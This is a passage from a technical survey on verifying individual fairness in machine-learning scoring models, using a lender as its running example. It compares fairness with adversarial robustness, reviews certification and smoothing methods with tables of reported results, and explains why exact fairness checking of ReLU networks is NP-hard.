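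If a panel judges 100,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs among a lender's 10,000 customers, 99.8% of pairs remain unjudged, and the two people in any of them could be at distance zero. Studying the model more closely would not help, because the missing information is about the people. If the lender assumes nothing about the distance metric, it can guarantee individual fairness only by giving everyone nearly the same score. This limit does not apply to a lender that has a formula for the distance between any two customers.

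As an alternative, Kim and colleagues propose metric multifairness, a condition on averages. It starts from a large collection of sets of pairs, for example all the sets that a short decision rule can pick out. For every set S in the collection, it requires

average of |f(x) − f(x')| over S ≤ average of d(x, x') over S + τ

The number of judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the collection of sets can be very large. The condition also protects many individual pairs. If the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the average score difference is at most 0.02. At most 10% of the pairs can have scores more than 0.2 apart, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.02.

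This gives up protection for people whom no set in the collection singles out. Kim and colleagues describe a collection that contains only comparisons between whole racial groups. If one group has better credit overall, the average distance between the groups is large, and the condition allows a large average difference in scores. A lender could then treat unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second. A richer collection prevents this but needs more judgements, and they prove that any method using substantially fewer would make almost useless predictions.

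### Impossible applicants and rare ones

The main objection to the worst case is that the pair that violates fairness may not describe real people. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, complain that covering every input means ensuring fair decisions for "a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan".

Much of the input space consists of unrealistic records. Monjezi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell artificial census records from real ones almost perfectly when they drew each feature independently at random. It was much less accurate on records from a generative model that had learned which features go together. A violating pair found by uniform random testing may therefore contain a combination of age, job and income that no real person has.

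The objection is convincing for applicants who cannot exist, because the model cannot harm them, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If one real person in a million belongs to a violating pair, a credit agency that scores 50 million people scores about 50 such people. The model will also give each of them the same score at every lender that uses it, for as long as their details stay the same.

One reply is to remove impossible inputs from X. Huang and colleagues warn that a solver may otherwise return combinations that cannot occur, such as someone who is both married and single when a form records marital status as several yes-or-no answers. John and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of each feature or adding linear constraints, although they report no experiments with either. A lender, for example, could restrict X to applicants who are at least 18 and have no more years of employment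 than their age minus 16. The proof would still cover every pair in the smaller space.

The lender then has to enforce the same constraints when it uses the model, because the proof no longer covers inputs that violate them. For example, if a mistyped date of birth records a 43-year-old applicant as three years old, the model will still return a score.

Constraints should also exclude only impossible records. A rule that nobody working eight hours a week earns $50,000 would fit most census records, but it would have removed the 60-year-old professional from X and hidden the violation. Models train on few examples of people with unusual records, so these people may need the guarantee most.

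### Guarantees for a population

Another reply is to give up on every pair and make a claim about the people a model is likely to meet. Rothblum and Yona draw two people independently from the population and require

Pr[ |f(x) − f(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ] ≤ α

where α and γ are small constants. Setting α to zero recovers a condition on essentially every pair in the population.

This condition carries over from a sample to the population, unlike perfect fairness. To check it, Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs, with each person in exactly one pair, and count the violations. The pairs are then independent, so standard statistics applies. If a model passes on a large enough sample, with high probability it also passes on the population with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving the permitted increase in either value quadruples the required sample size. The result holds for every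 model in a family at once, provided the family is not too flexible, so a learner can choose the most accurate model that passes on its sample.

The drawback is that individuals and small groups lose their protection, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge. With α = 0.01 and a population of 10,000, a model could treat 50 people unfairly compared with everyone else and still pass, because those 50 people appear in just under 1% of all pairs.

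The value of α also has to be very small, because most randomly drawn pairs are not similar. If every capacity is equally common, only about 2% of random pairs of the toy lender's applicants have capacities within 0.01 of each other. An epsilon-delta condition that tolerated violations in 2% of random pairs would therefore accept any model.

For models built from decision trees, Zhao and colleagues prove what share of inputs is fair instead of estimating it with a confidence level. These models divide X into finitely many boxes and give every input in a box the same score. For each two boxes with opposite labels, they use simple geometry to find the part of the first that lies within the permitted distance of the second. Adding up these parts, counting overlaps once, gives the share of X that belongs to violating pairs.

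Large models have too many boxes to check them all, but checking some of them still gives guaranteed limits on the fair share of X. If the boxes checked so far make up 80% of X, and inputs in violating pairs make up 5% of X, then the fair share is between 75% and 95%. This share measures volume, but applicants may be crowded into a small part of X, so a model that is fair on 99% of the input space could be unfair to half of a lender's applicants.

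Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that conditions on pairs may be too restrictive and do not directly identify who receives an inconsistent prediction. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. This gives each person a fairness score, but differences in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally similar neighbours with predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 matches the average exactly. With δ = 0.1, that person still forms a violating pair with each neighbour.

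Wicker and colleagues try to cover future applicants as well as present ones. For each person, they consider the largest score difference between that person and any similar input. They average this difference over the population, then look for the highest average in any population within a Wasserstein distance γ of the observed one. This distance measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. A limit on the highest average still holds if the mix of applicants changes moderately.

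To compute such a limit, they enclose all the inputs similar to a given person in a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each feature. They then compute a range that contains every score the network could give to inputs in the box, though the range may be wider than necessary. Next, they enlarge the boxes, dividing a total allowance that depends on γ among the people in the data to make the average range as wide as possible. The result is never below the true value for the observed data, but it can be far above it.

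They tested the method on American census data, using networks with two layers of 256 neurons each. The protected attribute was gender, the similarity threshold was 0.05, γ was 0.1, and each certificate used 1,000 people. The table compares networks whose only safeguard was removing gender from the inputs with networks trained to keep the certified limit low.

| Task | Gender removed: accuracy | Gender removed: certified limit | Trained for a low limit: accuracy | Trained for a low limit: certified limit |
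|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

A limit near 1 guarantees almost nothing, since scores cannot differ by more than 1. Such a limit does not show that the first group of networks was unfair, because the method may have overestimated how much their scores differ. The second group has meaningful guarantees, but its networks are 4 to 9.5 percentage points less accurate.

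Wicker and colleagues also trained networks on Californian data and set γ based on how much state populations differ. The certified limits were higher than the results measured in other states, but reasonably close for the networks trained for this guarantee. A lender expanding into a new region could use such a limit as a warning of how much less fair its model might become on average.

The certificate still limits only an average. An average of 0.042 over 1,000 people could mean that 42 of them each have a similar counterpart whose score differs from theirs by the full 1, while the other 958 have no similar counterpart with a different score. The observed people are also only a sample, and a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence, by Wicker and colleagues' formula. The limit of 0.042 on the income task therefore rises to about 0.085 for the wider population.

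## How individual fairness differs from local adversarial robustness

The certificates of Wicker and colleagues average, across people, the largest score difference between each person and any similar input. This per-person maximum comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output a great deal. A common example is a photograph of a road sign with a few altered pixels that a network mistakes for a different sign. Researchers had tools for proving that a network resists such changes before anyone tried to prove a network individually fair, and some of those tools carry over to fairness better than others.

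### One fixed input or two free ones

Local robustness at a given input x₀ requires that

for all x in X: if d(x₀, x) ≤ ε, then |f(x₀) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Epsilon-delta individual fairness requires that

for all x, x' in X: if d(x, x') ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ δ

In the first condition, x₀ is one particular input, such as a single applicant's form, and only x varies. In the second, both inputs range over all of X. Robustness researchers usually state the local condition for labels, requiring every neighbour of x₀ to get the same label as x₀, but the version for scores is easier to compare with fairness.

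A model is fair exactly when it passes the local check at every input in X, with the same metric, ε and δ, because "for all x and x'" means the same as "for each x, for all x'". Certifying only some inputs therefore does not establish fairness. *REGLO*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues, defines global robustness in the same way, as local robustness at every point of a region. The worst-case gap δmax(ε) is the largest change that any local check could find.

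Suppose a tester checks the toy loan model at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5 around three applicants.

| Applicant (x, a) | Score | Scores of similar applicants | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.05 |
| (0.52, 0) | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.41 |
| (0.70, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.05 |

All three checks pass. But the model is unfair at these settings, because (0.50, 0) scores 0.20 and (0.55, 1) scores 0.85, a difference of 0.65.

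Both applicants in this violating pair are similar to (0.52, 0), at distances of 0.02 and 0.03. The check around (0.52, 0) still passes because it compares each neighbour only with the applicant in the middle. One neighbour scores 0.24 below the middle applicant and the other scores 0.41 above, so their scores differ by 0.65.

A local check around either member of the pair would have found the violation. If capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the local check fails for only about 4% of applicants, all with capacities between 0.4875 and 0.5625.

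Local checks can together prove fairness if their neighbourhoods overlap enough. Suppose every input in X is within η (eta) of some checked input, and the score anywhere within ε + η of a checked input differs from the score at that checked input by at most δ/2. For any two inputs at distance at most ε, some checked input is within η of the first and therefore within ε + η of the second. Both scores are within δ/2 of the score at that checked input, so they are within δ of each other.

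For the toy model at ε = 0.01, a tester could check 100 capacities spaced 0.01 apart, so η is 0.005. The largest change within 0.015 of any of them is 0.23, which proves the model fair at δ = 0.46. This bound is loose, because the true gap is 0.17. The number of checks also grows too fast as features are added, as it does with a grid of test points. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, make the same objection to relying on local checks and add that robustness in the neighbourhoods checked does not imply robustness in any others.

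Khedr and Shoukry compared local and global checks in an experiment on predicting income from US census records. Two people counted as similar if they had different values for a sensitive attribute and their numerical features each differed by no more than a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, the verifier found no violation around any of the training records. When it searched over all pairs, it could certify only 66% of the regions into which the categorical features divide the input space. With a threshold of 0.05, it found no violation around 81% of the records and could certify only 6% of the regions.

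The two percentages count different things, so the difference between them means little. The results also can't all describe one fully checked network. The certified share of records rose from 89% at a threshold of 0.02 to 100% at 0.03, but a larger threshold only adds pairs that count as similar, which can't raise that share. Still, the network at 0.03 passed every local check around its training data and had violating pairs elsewhere, which is enough to show that local robustness does not guarantee individual fairness.

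### The same formula with a different metric

Some robustness researchers study the same condition as epsilon-delta fairness under another name. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a network (ε, δ)-globally robust if a given output differs by at most δ between any two inputs whose ℓ∞ distance is at most ε. This is epsilon-delta fairness with an ℓ∞ metric. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) states the same condition with ε and δ swapped. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats adversarial robustness and individual fairness as two cases of a single property.

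The metric determines whether the formula has anything to do with fairness. Under the ordinary ℓ∞ distance on the toy input space, changing the protected attribute from 0 to 1 moves an applicant a distance of 1. At ε = 0.05, two similar applicants therefore always have the same protected attribute, so the test cannot detect the attribute's effect. The model 0.4 + 0.2a plainly discriminates, since it scores people by the protected attribute alone. Yet its worst-case gap is zero at every ε below 1, which makes it perfectly robust in this sense.

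A fairness metric lets the protected attribute change freely. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), for example, allows any change to it while the other features match or differ only slightly. The neighbourhood of an applicant at (0.30, 0) in the toy input space is then two separate line segments, one for each value of a, rather than a small ball.

This difference between the two fields comes more from habit than from principle. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier also handles changes such as brightening or shifting an image, which can alter every pixel considerably. Gupta and colleagues describe semantic robustness, which uses a second model to turn each input into an embedding and measures the distance between embeddings, just as an embedding metric for people does.

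### Equal treatment and defence against attack

*fAux* (2022), which presents a method for testing individual fairness, also notes that the two formulas are nearly identical but distinguishes their purposes. Robustness tests look for a model's weaknesses against anomalous or adversarial inputs, while fairness tests look for sensitivity to protected attributes.

In an attack, one input is genuine and the other is an altered copy of it. The genuine input usually has a correct label, and the model fails if the alteration changes its answer. An attacker has to start from a genuine input, so local checks around genuine inputs address the threat directly, at least for the inputs checked.

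In a fairness complaint, the two inputs describe two people with equal claims to proper treatment, rather than an original and a tampered copy. It may not be clear whether the output for one person was too harsh or the output for the other was too generous. Individual fairness also doesn't depend on the correct label for either person.

The purpose also affects how reasonable it is to cover all of X. For an image classifier, most of the input space is meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that their global property covers this noise too, because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. Impossible loan applications are easier to rule out, so a lender has a better reason than the maker of an image classifier to want a guarantee for the whole space.

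### Comparing two runs of the model

When checking local robustness around (0.30, 0), a tester who already knows that this input scores 0.20 can test any of its neighbours with one run of the model. At δ = 0.5, the neighbour passes if its score is at most 0.70. Individual fairness has no fixed reference score, so a score of 0.85 for (0.55, 1) can be judged only by comparing it with the score of a similar applicant.

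Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty, because it relates several runs of a program to each other. A single run can violate an ordinary property, such as local robustness. Boetius and Leue attribute the difference to local robustness having a reference point, which global requirements usually lack.

A verifier built for ordinary properties can still handle fairness if it works on two copies of the model at once. For the toy model, the combined network is

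F(x, a, x', a') = |f(x, a) − f(x', a')|

The absolute value adds only two ReLU units, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The toy model is fair at (ε, δ) exactly when F is at most δ for all inputs with |x − x'| ≤ ε, which is a condition on single runs of F. Checking such a condition is already hard for the original model, and it is harder for F because F has four inputs instead of two and contains every unit of the original model twice.

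A violating pair also implies a steep slope at some single input. If two inputs at most ε apart have scores more than δ apart, the average slope between them exceeds δ/ε, so the slope must exceed δ/ε at some point between them. Fu and colleagues use a result of this kind to search for steep points instead of pairs. For the toy model at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the slope of 12 exceeds 0.5/0.05 = 10 and correctly indicates a violation. A steep slope doesn't guarantee a violation, however, because if the slope of 12 lasted for only 0.01 of capacity, the score would rise by just 0.12.

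Monitoring a deployed model for individual fairness also requires comparing runs. Gupta and colleagues built a monitor that has to store every past decision. When a new decision arrives, the monitor searches for similar past inputs with different outputs. By contrast, a lender that monitors approval rates by group can keep a few running totals and discard the individual decisions.

The monitor only covers people who have applied, so finding no violations does not prove that the model is fair. But it does not need to analyse the model's internal workings, and it worked on networks of more than 350 million parameters. It found many violations even in models trained to be robust. When it flags a pair of applicants, a lender could review the later applicant's case before acting on it, but the earlier applicant may have had a decision long ago.

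### The sigmoid at the end of the network

Many networks compute a real number z, called the logit, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A verifier that checks only labels can ignore the sigmoid, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the logit is positive. Biswas and Rajan use this shortcut to check the fairness of labels, where a violation is a pair of similar inputs, one with a positive logit and the other with a negative logit.

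A local check on scores can also avoid the sigmoid, because the tester can work out the permitted range of logits once and then compare only logits. Suppose δ = 0.1. If the logit at x₀ is 0, the neighbours' scores must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so their logits must be between about −0.41 and 0.41. If the logit at x₀ is 5, the score there is 0.993, and any logit above about 2.13 is acceptable.

For individual fairness, both logits vary, so the tester has no single range of allowed logits to check against. Raising a logit from 0 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.12, but raising it from 5 to 5.5 raises the score by only 0.003. Benussi and colleagues therefore keep the sigmoid in the optimisation problem. Because the sigmoid is curved, they have to enclose it between straight segments, even when the rest of the network has only ReLU units and linear steps.

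A cruder solution is to require that the logits of similar people differ by at most 4δ. This guarantees fairness because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, but it rejects many fair models. Logits of 3 and 8 are 5 apart, but the corresponding scores, 0.953 and 0.9997, differ by less than 0.05.

### Bounds that hold over the whole input space

Many verifiers save time by replacing each ReLU unit with linear upper and lower bounds on its output. These bounds depend on the range of the unit's possible inputs. If the range is entirely negative or entirely positive, the unit is linear there and the bounds are exact. If the range includes zero, the usual upper bound is the line that joins the outputs at the two ends of the range.

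Within ε = 0.05 of (0.30, 0), capacities range from 0.25 to 0.35 and both ReLU terms in the toy model are zero, so a verifier can compute the exact scores with almost no work. Over the whole input space, the first unit's input, x − 0.50, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.50 the unit outputs 0, but the verifier's upper limit is 0.25, and the coefficient of 12 turns this error into 3. With such limits on both units, the verifier can conclude only that the score at a = 0 is between −2.5 and 3.5, when it is actually between 0.2 and 0.8.

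For this reason, as Benussi and colleagues point out, local approximations from robustness research do not work for individual fairness. Some verifiers, including the one by Fukuda and colleagues, also bound the difference between the two copies of each unit. If one applicant's capacity is higher than another's by at most ε, each ReLU unit in the toy model outputs between 0 and ε more for that applicant. The score weights the units by 12 and −12, so the difference in capacity changes the score by at most 12ε. Adding 0.05 for the protected attribute gives a bound of 0.17 at ε = 0.01, which equals the worst-case gap. In larger networks these bounds are usually not exact, so the verifier may report violations that do not exist.

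### Smoothing a model with noise

Findings about robustness do not always transfer to fairness. For example, greater capacity generally makes networks easier to attack, but Benussi and colleagues' deeper networks had smaller certified gaps. Several methods have transferred, though what they guarantee has changed.

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, adapted randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. The method starts from any model that outputs labels. To score an applicant, it adds random noise to the application many times, runs the model on each altered copy, and takes the share of approvals as the new score. As a defence, smoothing gives each input its own radius within which the label cannot change, and the radius may be tiny for inputs near the decision boundary. Yeom and Fredrikson proved a guarantee that is the same everywhere. With suitable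 noise, the smoothed score h satisfies

|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every x and x'

whatever the original model was like. This is the Lipschitz condition of 2012, so the smoothed model is fair at (ε, ε) for every ε.

For a yes-or-no model and a weighted ℓ2 metric, the noise on feature i is normally distributed with variance 1/(2πwᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a capacity of at least 0.525 and wants the smoothed score to rise by at most 0.12 for each 0.01 of capacity. The distance is then 12·|x − x'|, the weight is 144, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.033. The fixed cut-off rejects an applicant at 0.5249 and approves one at 0.5251, but their smoothed scores are 0.499 and 0.501.

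The formula also shows a limitation, since the noise a feature needs grows without bound as its weight approaches zero. A protected attribute with a weight of zero would need infinite noise, which in practice means deleting it from the inputs.

Computing the exact smoothed score of a large network is not feasible, so Yeom and Fredrikson estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. For any given pair, there is at most a 0.00018 probability that the estimated scores differ by more than the permitted amount plus 0.01. A lender with 10,000 customers has about 50 million pairs, so about 9,000 of them could exceed that limit on average. Benussi and colleagues call the method's guarantees weak, which is reasonable for the estimates but not for the exact smoothed score, because the proof for the exact score covers every pair.

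The method also requires a lot of computation for each prediction, as Fu and colleagues object, and applying a fixed cut-off to the smoothed score removes the guarantee. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge the cut-off problem and report the average probability given to the correct label as well as accuracy.

On three of the four datasets used to test smoothing, the original networks were within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a simple logistic regression, so there was little accuracy to lose. On the fourth, where the task was to recognise epileptic seizures from brain recordings, the original network reached 96.6% and the logistic regression 82.2%. Smoothing with normally distributed noise reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points under two of the three metrics.

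The metrics' weights came from the logistic regressions, so features that predicted the outcome better counted for more. The weights did not reflect any human judgment about which people were similar. If the outcomes in the data reflect past discrimination, a model can repeat that discrimination and still count as fair under such a metric.

### Certifying one person at a time

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, kept the guarantee local. They divide a model into an encoder, which turns a description of a person into a short list of numbers, and a classifier, which decides from that list. Different organisations can own the two parts. Training encourages the encoder to give similar people nearly the same list. To certify a particular person x:

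1. The encoder's owner computes the largest distance between x's list and the list of any similar input, by solving a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers).
2. The classifier's owner proves that every list within that distance of x's list leads to the same label.

If both steps succeed, every input similar to x gets the same label as x. The classifier's owner does not need to know the similarity rule or see x's original description.

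A certified person cannot belong to any violating pair, even with someone who appears in no dataset, so both members of a violating pair must lack certificates. The table gives results for a rule that lets similar people differ in some categorical attributes, such as race, and slightly in numerical features.

| Dataset | People certified, ordinary training | People certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
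|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Law school | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

A person without a certificate may still have been treated fairly, because the second step covers every list within a certain distance, including some that no similar person would have. The step can therefore fail even when all similar people get the same label.

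The 97.6% for census income does not rule out a violation of the global condition. This rule lets numerical features vary a little, so by the boundary argument, any network whose decisions depend on them has violating pairs somewhere. Benussi and colleagues criticise the method for leaving this possibility open. Still, a person can learn something definite from a certificate for their own case.

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to images by combining it with smoothing. It uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to describe the set of similar individuals. The certificate is therefore meaningful only to the extent that the generative model correctly captures which individuals are similar.

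The check by Ruoss and colleagues took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset, so a lender could run it on each new application before making a decision. If the lender automated decisions only for applicants with certificates, any two similar applicants among them would get the same label. The other applicants would need a different procedure, and they would have made up 88% of people under ordinary training on the law school data.

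## Why exact checking is hard

To check a whole model exactly, instead of one person at a time, a verifier has to find the worst-case gap, or at least prove that it is no larger than δ. This is an optimisation problem:

maximise f(x) − f(x') over all x and x' in X with d(x, x') ≤ ε

The absolute value is no longer needed, because x and x' can swap places. The unknowns are the features of both applicants, so a form with 20 features gives 40 unknowns. John and colleagues set up the check essentially this way. When each feature has its own threshold, the similarity condition is a list of linear inequalities, which optimisation software handles easily, so most of the difficulty comes from f.

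The difference between a model's outputs for any pair of similar applicants is a lower bound on the maximum difference, but proving fairness requires an upper bound that holds for every pair.

### A linear score

Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each feature i can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ. Two applicants are similar if they differ by at most εᵢ on every feature. The constant b cancels, so

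f(x) − f(x') = w₁(x₁ − x₁') + … + wₙ(xₙ − xₙ')

The constraints on one feature do not involve the others, so we can maximise each term separately. The difference xᵢ − xᵢ' can be no larger than the threshold εᵢ and no larger than the feature's whole range, uᵢ − lᵢ. It can reach the smaller of these two limits in either direction, so

δmax = the sum over all features of |wᵢ|·min(εᵢ, uᵢ − lᵢ)

Here is the calculation for an invented lender whose score has the constant b = 0.1.

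| Feature | Range | Weight | Threshold | Contribution to δmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment capacity | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Years in current job | 0 to 40 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Missed payments | 0 to 5 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Protected attribute | 0 or 1 | 0.05 | none | 0.050 |

The worst-case gap is 0.081. For example, an applicant with capacity 0.51, 11 years in the job, one missed payment and a = 1 scores 0.491, while an applicant with capacity 0.50, 10 years in the job, two missed payments and a = 0 scores 0.410. The calculation also proves that no pair has a larger gap, and a computer could do it for a million features in under a second.

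Logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid to a linear logit, is almost as easy to check. The same formula gives Δ, the largest difference in logits between similar applicants. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so the worst pair has logits −Δ/2 and Δ/2, if X contains such a pair. Their scores differ by tanh(Δ/4), which is about 0.10 when Δ = 0.4.

Rules that link features, such as an age-dependent limit on years of employment, make the terms depend on each other. If all features are real numbers, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can still solve efficiently. If some features must be whole numbers, it becomes a mixed-integer linear program. John and colleagues note that solvers for these programs can take exponential time in the worst case but are fairly efficient on problems of reasonable size.

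### Climbing to the wrong maximum

A common way to maximise a complicated function is to start somewhere and keep making small changes that increase it. This works for a linear score, because any pair that small changes cannot improve is a worst pair. A nonlinear score can have many local maxima, where no small change increases the value although a larger one exists elsewhere.

Suppose the toy lender adds a gentler slope to its score, 3·ReLU(x − 0.20) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.25), so that the score also rises by 0.15 between capacities 0.20 and 0.25. Let ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. A solver that starts near 0.22 will reach a pair such as (0.22, 0) and (0.23, 1), whose scores differ by 0.08, and no small change increases that difference. The worst pairs, on the steep slope above 0.50, differ by 0.17, but to reach them the solver would have to cross a flat stretch where the difference is only 0.05. If it stops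 at 0.08, which is below δ, the check wrongly concludes that the model is fair.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show roughly how large such errors can be. They trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, and estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope. With only two inputs, they could get a very good approximation by searching a fine grid. They compared it with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a step down to escape a local maximum, and with a guaranteed but possibly loose upper bound.

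| Layers | Simulated annealing | Grid search | Better guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 21.47 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 72.87 |
| 7 | 5.27 | 6.51 | 130.2 |
| 10 | 5.77 | 17.1 | 2,463 |

For the ten-layer network, annealing found a third of the grid's value, which Scaman and Virmaux attribute to local maxima. The guaranteed bound was 144 times the grid's value. A grid takes too much computation when there are many inputs, which leaves only annealing and the guaranteed bound, both unreliable. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux's better upper bound was 5.45 million, and they could not tell whether the true Lipschitz constant was close to it.

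### Counting the pieces

An exact method exists for ReLU networks. A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is linear, and the inputs that produce that pattern are the ones that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For a pair of applicants, we fix a pattern for each, solve a linear program, and repeat for every combination of patterns. The largest result is the worst-case gap.

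The toy model has two units, so it has four conceivable on/off patterns for each value of a. The first unit is on when capacity exceeds 0.50 and the second when it exceeds 0.55, so the second is never on without the first. That leaves three linear pieces, and nine combinations for a pair of applicants. At ε = 0.01, an applicant below 0.50 and one above 0.55 cannot be similar, which rules out two combinations and leaves seven. The table gives the largest amount by which an applicant with a = 1 can outscore a similar applicant with a = 0.

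| Capacity of the applicant with a = 1 | Other applicant: 0 to 0.50 | Other applicant: 0.50 to 0.55 | Other applicant: 0.55 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | impossible |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 to 1 | impossible | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The other assignments of a give nothing larger, so the maximum is 0.17, as before.

A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so a pair of inputs has up to 4ᴺ combinations. With 50 units, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ linear programs, which would take 40 trillion years to solve at a billion per second. Most of these patterns are impossible when there are few features. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and a classical formula gives the maximum number of regions that 50 such boundaries can create.

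| Numeric features | Most pieces with 50 units | Most combinations for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,601 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 5.6 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 13 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces even with a single feature. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into another copy of itself doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies use only 40 units but have 2²⁰ pieces, over a million, and the output swings between 0 and 1 as x changes by less than a millionth.

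A problem can have many cases and still be easy. A computer can sort a thousand names almost instantly, even though they have an astronomical number of possible orders, because it doesn't have to try them all. To show that checking fairness has no similar shortcut, we need an argument that doesn't rely only on the number of cases.

### Short proofs of unfairness

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and co-NP is defined the same way for "no" answers. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for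 it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

Deciding whether a ReLU network is unfair is in NP, because a violating pair serves as evidence. An auditor can check the pair by running the model twice, confirming that the inputs are similar and comparing the scores. The evidence must be short, but the features in a pair might be fractions with an enormous number of digits. Wurm's proofs about robustness therefore use the pattern of on and off units as evidence instead of the pair. A linear program then determines in polynomial time whether a violation with that pattern exists. For a pair of inputs and a network of 50 units, the pattern has 100 on-or-off values. The argument requires a distance that linear inequalities can express, such as the largest difference on any feature, so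 it does not work for Euclidean distance.

Deciding whether a network is fair is therefore in co-NP. No known type of fairness proof is short for every fair network. The obvious proof checks every combination of pieces, of which there may be 10³⁰. If every fair network had a short, quickly checkable proof of fairness, the results below would imply that NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So a regulator can ask anyone who says a network is unfair for a violating pair, but cannot count on a lender with a fair network to produce a proof of manageable length.

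John and colleagues point out that if f can be any computer program, no algorithm can decide in every case whether f is fair, however long the algorithm runs.

### Puzzles in the form of fairness checks

John and colleagues state that checking individual fairness is NP-hard when the score is a polynomial of degree two or more. We can prove this briefly by showing how to turn an old puzzle about teams, which is known to be NP-hard, into a fairness check.

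An organiser has a list of rivals and wants to split people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Give each person i a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the score be

f(x) = the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of rivals i and j

If every xᵢ is 0 or 1, the values assign people to teams, and the score counts the pairs of rivals on different teams. If every xᵢ is 0.5, the score is 0. The score is convex (it curves upwards or is straight in every direction), so its maximum over the box is at a corner, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

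Let the distance between two inputs be their largest difference on any feature, and let ε = 0.5. The input with 0.5 everywhere is similar to every other input, so δmax equals the largest number of rivals that the organiser can separate. For three people who are all rivals of each other, the input (1, 0, 0) achieves the maximum of 2. A fast fairness check for such scores would therefore solve the maximum cut problem quickly. Dividing the score by the number of rival pairs keeps it between 0 and 1.

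The same proof works for a simple neural network. We can replace each square with |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which equals ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). The scores at the corners stay the same and the function is still convex, so checking fairness is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

Wurm starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. He builds a network with one input per letter:

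1. The network clips each input to the range from 0 to 1.
2. It computes a "true" signal, 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), and a "false" signal, 2·ReLU(0.5 − x). At most one of the two is positive.
3. For each clause, it adds up the three matching signals and caps the sum at 1.
4. The score is the sum over all n clauses.

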